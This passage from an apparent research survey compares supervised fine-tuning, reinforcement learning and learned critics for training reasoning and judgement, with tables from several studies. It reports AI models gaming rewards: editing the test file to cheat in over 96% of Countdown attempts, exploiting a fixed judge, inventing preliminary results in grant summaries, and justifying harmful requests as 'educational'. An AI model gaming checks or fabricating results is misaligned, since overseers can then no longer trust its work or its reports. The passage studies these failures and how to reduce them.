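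RARO's critic is a language model that reasons about an answer and then labels it. If r is the probability that the critic outputs the label "expert", the update above becomes ordinary RL in which the critic gets a reward of 1 for each correct label. GRPO can therefore train both the critic and the policy, and the same weights are used for both.

### Pairs, ties and a memory of old tricks

A critic that sees one answer at a time has a harder job as the model improves. Faced with a perfect imitator it can only guess, and the model's reward becomes noise. RARO therefore shows the critic an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question. The critic picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. In the two mathematical tasks, the rewards were:

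| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Model earns |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is less than 55% sure does best by declaring a tie. A model whose answers match the expert's then receives a steady reward of 0.6, instead of the random 0 or 1 it would get from a guessing critic. During training on mathematics problems, ties settled at about 70% of verdicts.

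Cai and colleagues also keep a replay buffer, a store of past answers that supplies half of the critic's training pairs. They removed each component in turn and measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% |
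| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| SFT, for comparison | 35.7% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The last two changes to RARO removed its whole advantage over SFT. Without reasoning, the critic labelled every pair a tie. When the buffer was removed, rewards swung widely after about 300 steps, apparently because the model could reuse old tricks that the critic no longer detected. Eventually this critic also labelled every pair a tie.

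### How close a learned critic comes to a verifier

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with SFT and with RL using a true verifier. In their Countdown task, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In their poetry task, it writes a poem from a short prompt, and GPT-5 compares that poem with a published one.

| Task | Model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
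| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against expert poems | 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | no verifier |

RARO closed about four fifths of the gap between SFT and the verifier on Countdown, and almost two thirds on DeepMath. After training, using the critic to choose among 16 attempts at each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

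On Countdown, the model learned to search. In one printed example, it tries 19 combinations, notes that each is too high or too low, and succeeds with the twentieth. The demonstrations contained only finished expressions, so the model couldn't have copied this behaviour from them. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7%.

But the SFT models in this comparison learned from answers alone. DeepMath includes worked reasoning, which Cai and colleagues left out for every method because RARO doesn't use it. So their results don't show that a critic beats SFT on full trajectories. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a closer comparison, because both methods learned from experts' written reasoning. Its critic-based method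 beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions each time. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 85.8% with the critic-based method and 70.1% with SFT.

A newer method does not use pairs. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate critic, often much larger than the model, and uses the critic's probability as the reward. It pauses the critic's training when the critic gets too far ahead of the model.

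| Task | SFT | RL with a verifier | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 93.8 | 94.9 |
| Countdown puzzles written as code | 44.9 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Working out a molecule's formula | 94.5 | 67.9 | 81.6 |

The scores are out of 100, and those for Countdown may include partial credit. SFT again learned from answers without reasoning, and it beat the other methods by a wide margin on the chemistry task. A larger critic raised the Countdown score substantially, from 71.8 with a critic the same size as the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 87.8 with a 32-billion-parameter critic. The critic-only runs also lasted longer than the verifier runs.

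These results show that a critic can recover much of a verifier's signal from examples, but the tasks make this unusually easy. When a question has one right answer, an answer passes as the expert's exactly when it is correct. Both studies also used a verifier to filter the Countdown demonstrations, keeping only puzzles that the demonstrating model had solved. Expert proposals for an experiment aren't guaranteed to be good, and two good ones may have little in common.

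### VARL: a critic beside a verifier

On many tasks a test can check only part of what matters. For example, tests can show that a bug fix works but can't show that a colleague would want to read it. Damani and colleagues' method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies a verifier's score by a critic's:

R(y) = v(y) · D(φ(y))

Here v is 1 if the attempt passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and D is the critic's probability that the attempt is a demonstration. The feature map φ determines the critic's input. A fix that passes its tests and gets 0.3 from the critic receives a reward of 0.3, while one that fails receives 0, however human it looks. The critic trains only on attempts that pass, so it can't identify demonstrations just by detecting broken code.

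Using D itself as the second factor matters because a common alternative, the log odds log(D / (1 − D)), would give the passing fix −0.85. A failing fix would still get zero, so the model would get less reward for a correct fix than for a failing one.

For bug fixes, the feature map removes the model's reasoning. For stories, a language model first writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the critic reads only that description. When the critic read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The model's stories grew and shrank as the model and critic adapted to each other, and the verifier's scores were lower.

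| Task | Measure | Before | After VARL | RL with the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Fixes that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, but rewrites whole programs |
| Stories | Wins against human stories | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories are ominous |
| Countdown with a flawed verifier | Puzzles truly solved | 20% | 60% | Cheats almost every time |

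The "verifier" for stories was a language model that compared each generated story with a human one, and a stronger model judged the final results. Only about 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone. RL on the verifier's judgements had trained the model to write repeatedly in a style that the verifier rated highly.

In the third task, the model could edit the file that tested its answer. Ordinary RL after SFT cheated in more than 96% of attempts, even with a KL penalty, while VARL brought cheating down to 1% after a brief rise around step 30. The formula for the ideal critic may explain the drop. About 10% of the demonstrations cheated, so if 90% of the model's passing attempts cheat, a critic that considers only whether an attempt cheats gives a cheating attempt 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because it compares token probabilities, and a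 cheating answer can share most of its tokens and local patterns with an honest one.

### Edit size was easier to learn than correctness

The bug-fixing experiment also tested each source of training separately. The data was 22,000 faulty programs, each with a human correction, and people usually change very little when they fix a bug. A model trained with SFT alone and a model trained on the critic's score alone both learned to make small edits, but neither became much better at fixing bugs.

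In one example, a program used the wrong symbol for raising a number to a power. It also tried to store the result of a Python command that sorts a list but returns nothing, so it had no list to work with. The SFT model made a small, tidy edit that corrected the symbol but left the second mistake, and the program still crashed. The VARL model corrected both mistakes and changed little else.

Damani and colleagues' explanation is that the size of an edit is visible in a demonstration, whereas its correctness is only implicit. They add that if the critic had learned to recognise correct fixes, its score would have worked as a verifier and accuracy would have risen.

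This seems to conflict with Bou and colleagues' results, where critics did learn correctness. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since a number or formula leaves little room for style, while a program offers many clues besides correctness. Training time may matter too. One pass through the bug-fixing data took about 170 updates, with a critic the same size as the model. Bou and colleagues needed 4,000 updates and a much larger critic to overtake the verifier on Countdown. The critic may learn style first, and a longer run might have reached correctness.

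The finding is still a serious warning for judgement tasks. The text of a proposal shows its length, cautious tone and list of alternative explanations, but not whether it describes the most informative experiment. In VARL, the tests made up for what the critic missed. A team choosing experiments has no such tests, so its agent could learn to write like a good researcher without choosing any better than before.

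### Two predictions about surface features

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this problem better or worse. Żołna and colleagues found that it got worse with simulated robots. Their ordinary adversarial agent could learn to lift a block but failed when other objects were in the scene. Early in training, the critic can distinguish the expert from the agent because only the expert lifts the block. Once the agent lifts it too, irrelevant details such as the positions of other objects become the best way to distinguish them. The reward then has little to do with the task, and performance falls.

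Bou and colleagues expect the opposite. Once the model's outputs match the expert demonstrations in length and formatting, the critic can no longer use these features to tell them apart and has to rely on deeper differences.

Both predictions follow from the fact that a critic uses whatever differences remain. Which one holds depends on which differences the model can remove. A robot can't change the lighting or the objects' starting positions, but a language model writes every token of its answer, so the hopeful prediction is more plausible for text. That prediction also requires a critic that can detect the deeper difference. If the critic can't distinguish an informative experiment from an uninformative one, the reward will depend on quirks of the experts' writing once everything else matches.

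Developers can make surface features less useful to the critic. Żołna and colleagues penalised their critic for distinguishing expert from agent using the opening frames of a video, before either had begun the task. Fanconi and colleagues warn that labelling all expert work good and all model work bad teaches the critic to recognise style. So they count the model's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and they create bad examples in an expert's style by inserting errors into expert reasoning. But matching the model's answer to the expert's requires a way to tell when two answers agree, which is easy for a number and hard for a research proposal.

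Another approach is to make the reward readable. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for a reward, written as code, that explains expert trajectories, and tests this method on tasks that include operating an Android phone. A person can read such a reward and see whether it depends on something irrelevant. By contrast, Cai and colleagues say it is still hard to extract a stable set of standards from their critic, even though it explains its verdicts. Code suits tasks with an exact definition of success, so it may not help much with fuzzy ones.

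### Errors and inventions that look expert

A critic's only standard is the experts' work, so it rewards their mistakes too. In VARL's Countdown task, 10% of the demonstrations cheat. Once the model cheats in only 1% of its passing attempts, cheating is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's work. An ideal critic that looked only at whether an attempt cheats would then score a cheating attempt 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, which would push the model back towards cheating 10% of the time. This didn't happen in the experiment, perhaps because the model cheated too rarely for RL to reinforce it. But if all the experts made the same mistake, the critic would reward it.

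Rewarding a model for resembling the demonstrations can also reward it for making things up. Bou and colleagues used a critic with 235 billion parameters to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write summaries of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Evaluators who had a biomedical doctorate or were working towards one then tried to tell a generated summary from a real one. They were wrong 55% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 44% before training. Five language models given the same task were wrong 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% before training.

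In one of the successful summaries, the model described preliminary studies in which its new treatment worked better in mice than a leading drug candidate. It had been given only a title, so it had made these studies up. Real proposals report preliminary results, and a critic that sees only the title and summary cannot check them. An agent trained this way on the running example might write that the database held no earlier results when it had not searched it. A critic that also read the tool calls could notice the missing search. Bou and colleagues similarly suggest giving the model and the critic real results to work from.

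The grant experiment is stronger than the earlier evidence on open-ended writing because it used a larger model and human evaluators. But the evaluators judged whether a summary was real, not whether the proposed research was good. In the poetry and story experiments, language models judged quality, and the models that wrote the text had at most 8 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues' method won about 64 of 256 poetry comparisons, against 15 for SFT. Rewards oscillated during training, and they reported the version with the best validation score. A team would still need a grader to choose a version this way.

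### Using a learned grader on judgement tasks

Despite these weaknesses, learned critics can help teach a model to reason without showing it any expert reasoning, which SFT on bare answers can't do. RARO and the method from Bou and colleagues both did this. A team may have years of records of which experiments its best researchers chose, but few notes on how they chose them. A critic could make those records useful for training an agent to reason about the choice, although none of these studies tried this on research decisions.

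There is also a good case for training the critic alongside the model, because a critic that keeps learning can stop rewarding a trick once the model overuses it. Bou and colleagues compared their method with RL on the verdicts of a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each generated summary of a research paper with a real biomedical one. The fixed judge's reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 summaries were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a critic that kept learning, the summaries moved into biomedicine and remained varied.

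VARL suggests using whatever partial checks a task allows. In the running example, a program could confirm that a proposal fits the budget and that the agent opened every file the proposal cites. The critic would then score only the proposals that pass. These checks would rule out some inventions, but the choice among the rest would still depend on the critic.

The team can use twin cases to test the critic on that choice before training anything with it. Suppose an expert's proposal in the original case is to test the old model, and the team moves that proposal into the twin. The old model has already faced the new wording there, so the proposal is wrong even though it still reads like an expert's. If the critic scores it equally highly in both cases, it has learned how experts write but not how they choose. The team could also use swapped proposals as bad examples when training the critic,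 much like Fanconi and colleagues' corrupted reasoning, as long as it keeps other pairs back for the test.

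## Does training on demonstrations generalise or memorise?

A model trained on demonstrations may learn something it can use in new cases, or only responses that suit the cases it has seen. The difference matters a lot because no collection of demonstrations covers every situation an agent will meet. It is also the first point on which the positions' predictions conflict. Supporters of demonstrations expect good data to teach skills that carry over, while supporters of rewards often reply that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

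### A changed rule

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 study by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, which tested an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In the first, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through city streets. It gives its turns as compass points during training, and as "left", "slightly right" and so on in the test. In both tasks, the instructions always state the current rule.

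Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then used equal computing power to give one version more SFT on expert answers and another RL, in which a program checked each answer and the model could try again. They also tested both versions on unfamiliar images, using red cards after training on black ones and cities around the world after training on New York.

| Task | What changed | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
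|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | Value of face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | Value of face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | Names of directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | Names of directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, as images | Colour of cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, as images | Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

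SFT lowered all six scores, and RL raised them. The most striking loss was in text navigation, where the streets and landmarks stayed the same and only the names of the directions changed. The rule changes are much like the twin cases described earlier, in that the problem looks familiar but one line of the instructions changes the correct answer.

The navigation scores for renamed directions count correct steps, not completed routes. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The last row covers only 18 routes, so SFT's drop there is a single route. RL's gains with the new card values are small and depended on retries. In the text version, RL improved the score by about half a point with one attempt per problem and by six points with ten attempts.

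The SFT data was also narrow. Each example showed a perfect answer under a single rule, so the model could lower its loss without using the rule. But the RL version was also trained under a single rule, and it performed better when the rule changed. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself.

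### The reward hidden in the SFT loss

One proposed cause is the way SFT treats unlikely tokens. Jiang and colleagues had already described SFT as RL with a reward for reproducing the demonstration exactly. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, work out how large that reward is. For instructions x and a demonstration y*, SFT moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(y* | x)

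RL moves them in a direction averaged over the model's own attempts y:

E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

To put SFT in the same form, suppose the model samples its own attempts and only those identical to the demonstration count. The model produces such an attempt with probability π(y* | x), so dividing by that probability restores the original update:

∇ log π(y* | x) = E[(1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

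The term 1[y = y*] is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Comparing the last two formulas shows that SFT's implicit reward is 1/π(y | x) for an exact match. A demonstration that the model would write half the time earns 2, and one it would write 1% of the time earns 100. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the model overfit demonstrations it was unlikely to write.

The identity alone doesn't prove that SFT generalises badly, since the large reward exactly offsets how rarely the model would earn it. But it suggests a simple change, which Wu and colleagues call dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). They multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability pₜ:

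L(θ) = − Σ [pₜ] · log pₜ

The square brackets mean that training treats this factor as a fixed number. The change reverses which tokens matter most. A model computes a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. SFT pushes up the demonstrated token's score with a force of 1 − p, and DFT with a force of p(1 − p):

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
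|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 21.3% across five mathematics tests before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered the model's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. These tests show that DFT helps with harder problems in the same subject, which requires less generalisation than handling a changed rule.

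DFT could be a poor choice for teaching judgement. In the running example, the most valuable step is the search for an old result on the reworded questions. If the model would almost never run that search, the search's first tokens have a low probability and DFT gives them almost no weight. Down-weighting unlikely tokens protects a model from strange or careless demonstrations, but it also slows learning from an expert who does something the model would not have done.

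### Smaller changes to the model

A second explanation is that SFT may cause more forgetting than RL. RL can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes at least sometimes, so the trained model tends to stay close to the starting one. SFT can train the model on tokens it would almost never write, and the large changes this requires may damage other abilities.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference inside the models. They trained two base models on the same mathematics problems, once with SFT on a teacher's full reasoning and once with RL that rewarded correct final answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with RL. But its score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, and only to 76.1% after RL.

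Shi and colleagues compared the models' internal activity using a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activity of two models with one shared list of features. Features are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable functions. Each is scored from 0 (found only in the base model) to 1 (found only in the trained model). Most features scored about 0.5 under both methods, but SFT produced many above 0.8. It also left some near 0, which the trained model had largely stopped using. RL produced few of either kind. The features most specific to SFT appeared early and stayed, while those most specific to RL kept changing until late in training.

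They then picked out features that were more active in the RL-trained model on questions where it succeeded and the base model failed. Sixteen such features in one model and 50 in the other were common to all five general tests. Switching these features off made the RL-trained models fail 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the test. Turning them up in the base models let those models succeed on 13% to 56%.

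This suggests that the base models already had much of the necessary knowledge and that RL made them use it. However, the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. The RL-trained model had answered all of them correctly and the base model none, so any disturbance could only lower the RL-trained model's score and raise the base model's. The difference in how many features each method adds or removes is firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on these questions.

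### Noticing a wrong answer

SFT may also fail to teach a model when to reject its own work. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SFT and RL to train models to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. The SFT demonstrations included checking and retrying. They then tested the models on multiplying three-digit numbers by increasingly long ones. When the longer number had six digits, the RL model was right 90% of the time and the SFT model 49%. When it had nine digits, the figures were 34% and 0%.

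They separate two abilities, getting an attempt right and deciding whether to keep it. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the model keeps every right answer but rejects a wrong one with probability r and tries again, its final accuracy is

p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

Suppose p is 20%. A model that never rejects a wrong answer ends up at 20%, one that rejects half of them reaches 33%, and one that rejects 90% reaches 71%. On the harder problems, the RL model still rejected roughly 40% to 60% of its wrong answers. The SFT model's rate fell close to zero, even though its training had included many examples of rejection.

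Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the length of the attempts. An attempt takes up hundreds of tokens and the decision to keep it takes only a few, so the attempts dominate the SFT loss. But RL updates also add up over tokens, which makes this explanation less convincing than the measurements. The measurements matter for judgement because an agent that misreads the log in the running example has to notice its mistake before it spends the budget. However, arithmetic answers are either right or wrong, and it is unclear whether the same gap would appear on tasks where the model's first answer is unwise rather than incorrect.

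### Longer training, better data and stronger models

Experiments so far have used different demonstrations, models and training lengths. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* and found that SFT can generalise well under the right ones. Their main dataset contains about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning from a stronger model, filtered to keep only correct answers.

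After one pass through this data, a 14-billion-parameter model had, as usual, improved a lot at mathematics but gained little on some tests in other areas and got worse on others. When Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes, scores on programming, science and following instructions often dipped at first, then rose above their starting level. At about the same time, the model's answers first grew very long, as it kept exploring unproductive ideas, then became shorter and more accurate.

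A researcher who stops training during the dip would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. This may affect Shi and colleagues' results, because their SFT checkpoints cover only one pass through the data. It explains the navigation result less easily, because Chu and colleagues found that more SFT made performance worse. Ren and colleagues note that the navigation demonstrations contained no long reasoning.

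The quality and form of the demonstrations also made a large difference. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's percentage scores after full training on each dataset.

| Demonstrations | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
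| The same answers without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Lower-quality solutions from NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The Countdown row is the best evidence against pure memorisation. The model was fine-tuned only on reasoning about how to reach a target number with simple arithmetic, yet it improved by nearly nine points on graduate-level science questions. The puzzles contain no science, so the model probably learned a way of working, such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. But the same training made it slightly worse at following instructions, which is closer to what it must do when a rule changes.

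The data in Wu and colleagues' experiments also came from NuminaMath, which lowered all four scores. Some of DFT's advantage may therefore come from ignoring bad demonstrations, and that advantage could be smaller with better ones.

Weaker models gained little from the same reasoning data, or got worse, and tended to write longer answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that these models copied the look of careful reasoning without learning to reason. After training on long reasoning, models, including strong ones, also complied with more harmful requests, often after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes". The reasoning habits that helped with science seem to have also helped the models produce these justifications.

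### The same number of attempts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another imbalance in the usual comparison. RL trains on several attempts at every problem, while SFT typically trains on one correct solution. With eight attempts per problem, RL has eight times as much training data.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured general reasoning as the average score on twelve tests in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. The base model scored 33.8, and RL raised this to 43.8. For SFT, they used attempts from the stronger Qwen3-14B and from the RL-trained model.

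In the first comparison, each SFT dataset had about 15,000 correct attempts, one for each problem the source could solve. With this data, SFT matched RL on mathematics but not on general reasoning. Attempts by the RL-trained model worked better than those by the stronger model, and a mixture worked better still. The first result fits the idea that demonstrations close to the model's own behaviour do less damage.

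Hou and colleagues then made the datasets larger. For the second size, they included as many correct attempts at each problem as RL had found, about 39,000 in total, which brought SFT's general reasoning to slightly below RL's. For the third, they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, bringing the total to about 138,000, the same as in RL.

| Training | Attempts in the SFT data | General reasoning |
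|---|---|---|
| None | none | 33.8 |
| SFT, all from Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 34.9 |
| SFT, all from the RL-trained model | about 15,000 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model, 30% from Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, all from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, all from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |
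| RL | none | 43.8 |

The best SFT model scored 0.6 points higher than RL. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues trained each version only once and tried several mixtures, so this is better read as a tie. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base and got 42.6 for the best mixture and 42.5 for RL. This time the best mixture was half and half, so the ideal proportions seem to depend on the model.

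The larger datasets also required more computation, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, Hou and colleagues kept the computation about the same but trained for several passes on smaller sets of attempts. This led to worse general reasoning than one pass through the full set. Ren and colleagues had found the opposite. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000. Their demonstrations came from a much stronger model, so a single pass may have been too little to learn any of them properly. In both studies, new examples helped once the model had trained enough to use them.

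Hou and colleagues think the extra attempts help because they include rarer ways of solving problems. A language model labelled 138 methods in the data, such as arguments from symmetry or proof by contradiction. One attempt per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight attempts covered 132. When the researchers removed attempts that used the rarer methods, the SFT model's correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, used those methods 40 times instead of 108. They also prove, for a very simple one-layer model, that SFT generalises to methods that are common enough in its data and can fail on very rare ones, while RL learns them all about equally.

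RL may also learn from a better selection of problems, since it learns nothing from those the model always or never solves. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap with RL. Hou and colleagues' results offer some support for filtering out problems that are too hard. When they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL, SFT produced better general reasoning despite the smaller dataset.

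### How much of the dispute this settles

For tasks with known answers, these results rule out the strongest form of the slogan. A model trained on mathematics alone with the ordinary SFT loss can improve in other subjects as much as an RL-trained model. The choice of demonstrations, their number and the length of training can matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

These results don't show that RL was unnecessary, because the best SFT datasets came mostly from a model that RL had already trained. RL had therefore already found good attempts close to the model's own behaviour. When all the attempts came from the stronger model, SFT achieved less than a third of RL's gain, even with 138,000 of them. The comparison also counts only the attempts used in training, although Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts at each problem to find one correct answer for the first SFT datasets.

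The general reasoning score also depends on whether the scoring program can read the model's answers. About four fifths of RL's total gain came from three of the twelve tests, and the largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, from 9.2% to 45.7%. Questions there have up to ten options, so guessing would earn about 10%. SFT on the smaller Qwen3-14B dataset scored only 1.1%, probably because the model often failed to give its answer in a readable form. That is a real failure to adapt, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could reason about the subject.

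The two sides also test different kinds of generalisation. Ren et al. and Hou et al. mostly ask whether training on mathematics helps in other subjects, while Chu et al. ask whether a model can handle a familiar problem under a new rule. A model could do well in other subjects and still do badly when a rule changes. No one has yet repeated the navigation experiment with the larger, more varied data that helped SFT elsewhere.

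### What carries over to judgement tasks

A team teaching an agent to choose experiments, as in the running example, has no known answers, so it can't simply follow Hou and colleagues' method. That method used known answers to train the RL model that wrote most of the best data, to pick out correct attempts, and to decide how many right and wrong attempts to include for each problem.

The results for wrong attempts are more encouraging. These attempts made up 71% of the largest dataset, and the model trained on all their tokens. Replacing about 10,000 of them with correct attempts made no clear difference: the general reasoning score was 43.4 with the replacements and 43.7 without them. A team might not need to identify every good trajectory, which agrees with the earlier finding that failed software trajectories taught an agent nearly as much as successful ones.

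But a wrong answer in mathematics can follow from mostly sound work. Hou and colleagues had two language models examine 10,000 wrong attempts from each source. One rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. A single slip near the end can make the answer wrong. A poor choice of experiment is more likely to come from the reasoning itself, such as failing to notice that two things changed at once. Mistakes in mathematics may also vary a lot between attempts, whereas researchers can share a bias.

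The card game's SFT data never varied the rule, so the loss didn't train the model to pay attention to the rule. Research demonstrations could have the same gap if the team always rewords the test questions on the same day as the training run. The team could include demonstrations of both twin cases, so that the model has to use the date to predict the expert's choice.

None of these studies trained a model on both versions of a rule and then tested it on a third. In the running example, a suitable third case would be that someone had already tried the old model on half of the reworded questions. An agent that had only memorised the two earlier cases would have no reason to check how many questions that result covered.

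## What demonstrations leave out when quality depends on judgement

When a researcher checks how many questions an old result covers, the trajectory may show the check but not the reason for it. The positions also differ on whether a record of good decisions contains what made them good. If it does, a team can teach judgement by collecting more and better records; otherwise, an agent could copy the records perfectly and still choose badly.

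A trajectory can omit the options the expert rejected, facts the expert learned elsewhere, and the reasons for the expert's decisions. It also mixes those decisions with the expert's writing style, and a model may learn the style more easily.

### The options an expert rejected

The demonstration in the running example ends with a proposal to test the old model on the reworded questions. The researcher may have considered running a second random seed and decided against it, but the record doesn't show this, so SFT doesn't penalize that option any less than a foolish one.

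Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the agent find out what the alternatives lead to. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposes other actions. Software then carries out the expert's action and the alternatives and records what happens after each. No one scores the results. Zhang and colleagues use them in two ways:

- **Predicting outcomes.** The model learns to predict what follows each action, including its own mistakes, and then goes through ordinary SFT.
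- **Explaining the expert's choice.** The model sees the outcomes and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. SFT then trains it to write the explanation followed by the expert's action.

In a shopping task with a $20 limit, for example, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model proposes a $30 red one. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the budget, a lesson that applies to other purchases too.

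The table shows success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same number of training steps for each method.

| Task | SFT | Predicting outcomes | Explaining the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

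Explanations helped most with travel planning and science, where the agent has to reason through several steps or constraints. On the shopping task, each method did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than SFT did with all of them.

The explanations had to be based on real outcomes. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its shopping score fell to 25.0%, far below ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to invented facts in the explanations. They also found that two to four alternatives per step worked best for this method, partly because larger sets sometimes included another action that would have succeeded. An explanation of why such an action is worse teaches the model something false. This could happen often on tasks that need judgement, where several choices may be good.

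Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, object that a model trained on explanations is still copying a fixed text. They instead train the model to pick the better of two actions, one from the expert and one proposed by the untrained model, shown in random order. They use GRPO, with a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action, whatever reasoning the model wrote. The model then goes through ordinary SFT, and optionally RL on task success. It is not shown pairs when it later performs tasks.

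These results are for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns give success rates in percent, and the third gives an average score out of 100.

| Training | Household tasks | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Twice as much SFT | 84.8 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT with explanations | 86.4 | 30.9 | 22.8 |
| Choosing, then SFT | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
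| Choosing, then SFT, then RL | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Practice at choosing was clearly helpful on the science tasks, where it raised task success more than RL did. On the shopping tasks, extra SFT accounts for nearly all of the gain over ordinary SFT. The comparison with explanations is less certain, because explanations added only 0.9 points on science here, while Zhang and colleagues gained 13.3 with a different model. The effect of explanations may depend on the model or on how researchers implement the method.

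Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model's reasoning affected its choices. On 400 new household pairs, it picked the expert's action 86.5% of the time, and 80.75% when it had to answer without reasoning. When they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, it still chose correctly in about half the cases, compared with 2% for the original model. Practice at choosing made the model much less likely to follow a wrong argument, though most of its accuracy didn't depend on written reasoning.

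The method relies on the expert's action being better than the model's. This is reasonable when an untrained model picks from a list of household commands. In the running example, though, the model's proposal might be as good as the expert's and still count as wrong. It is also easier to tell who wrote a research proposal than who chose a command such as "open the drawer". The model could therefore earn its reward by recognising how experts write, a weakness that learned critics share.

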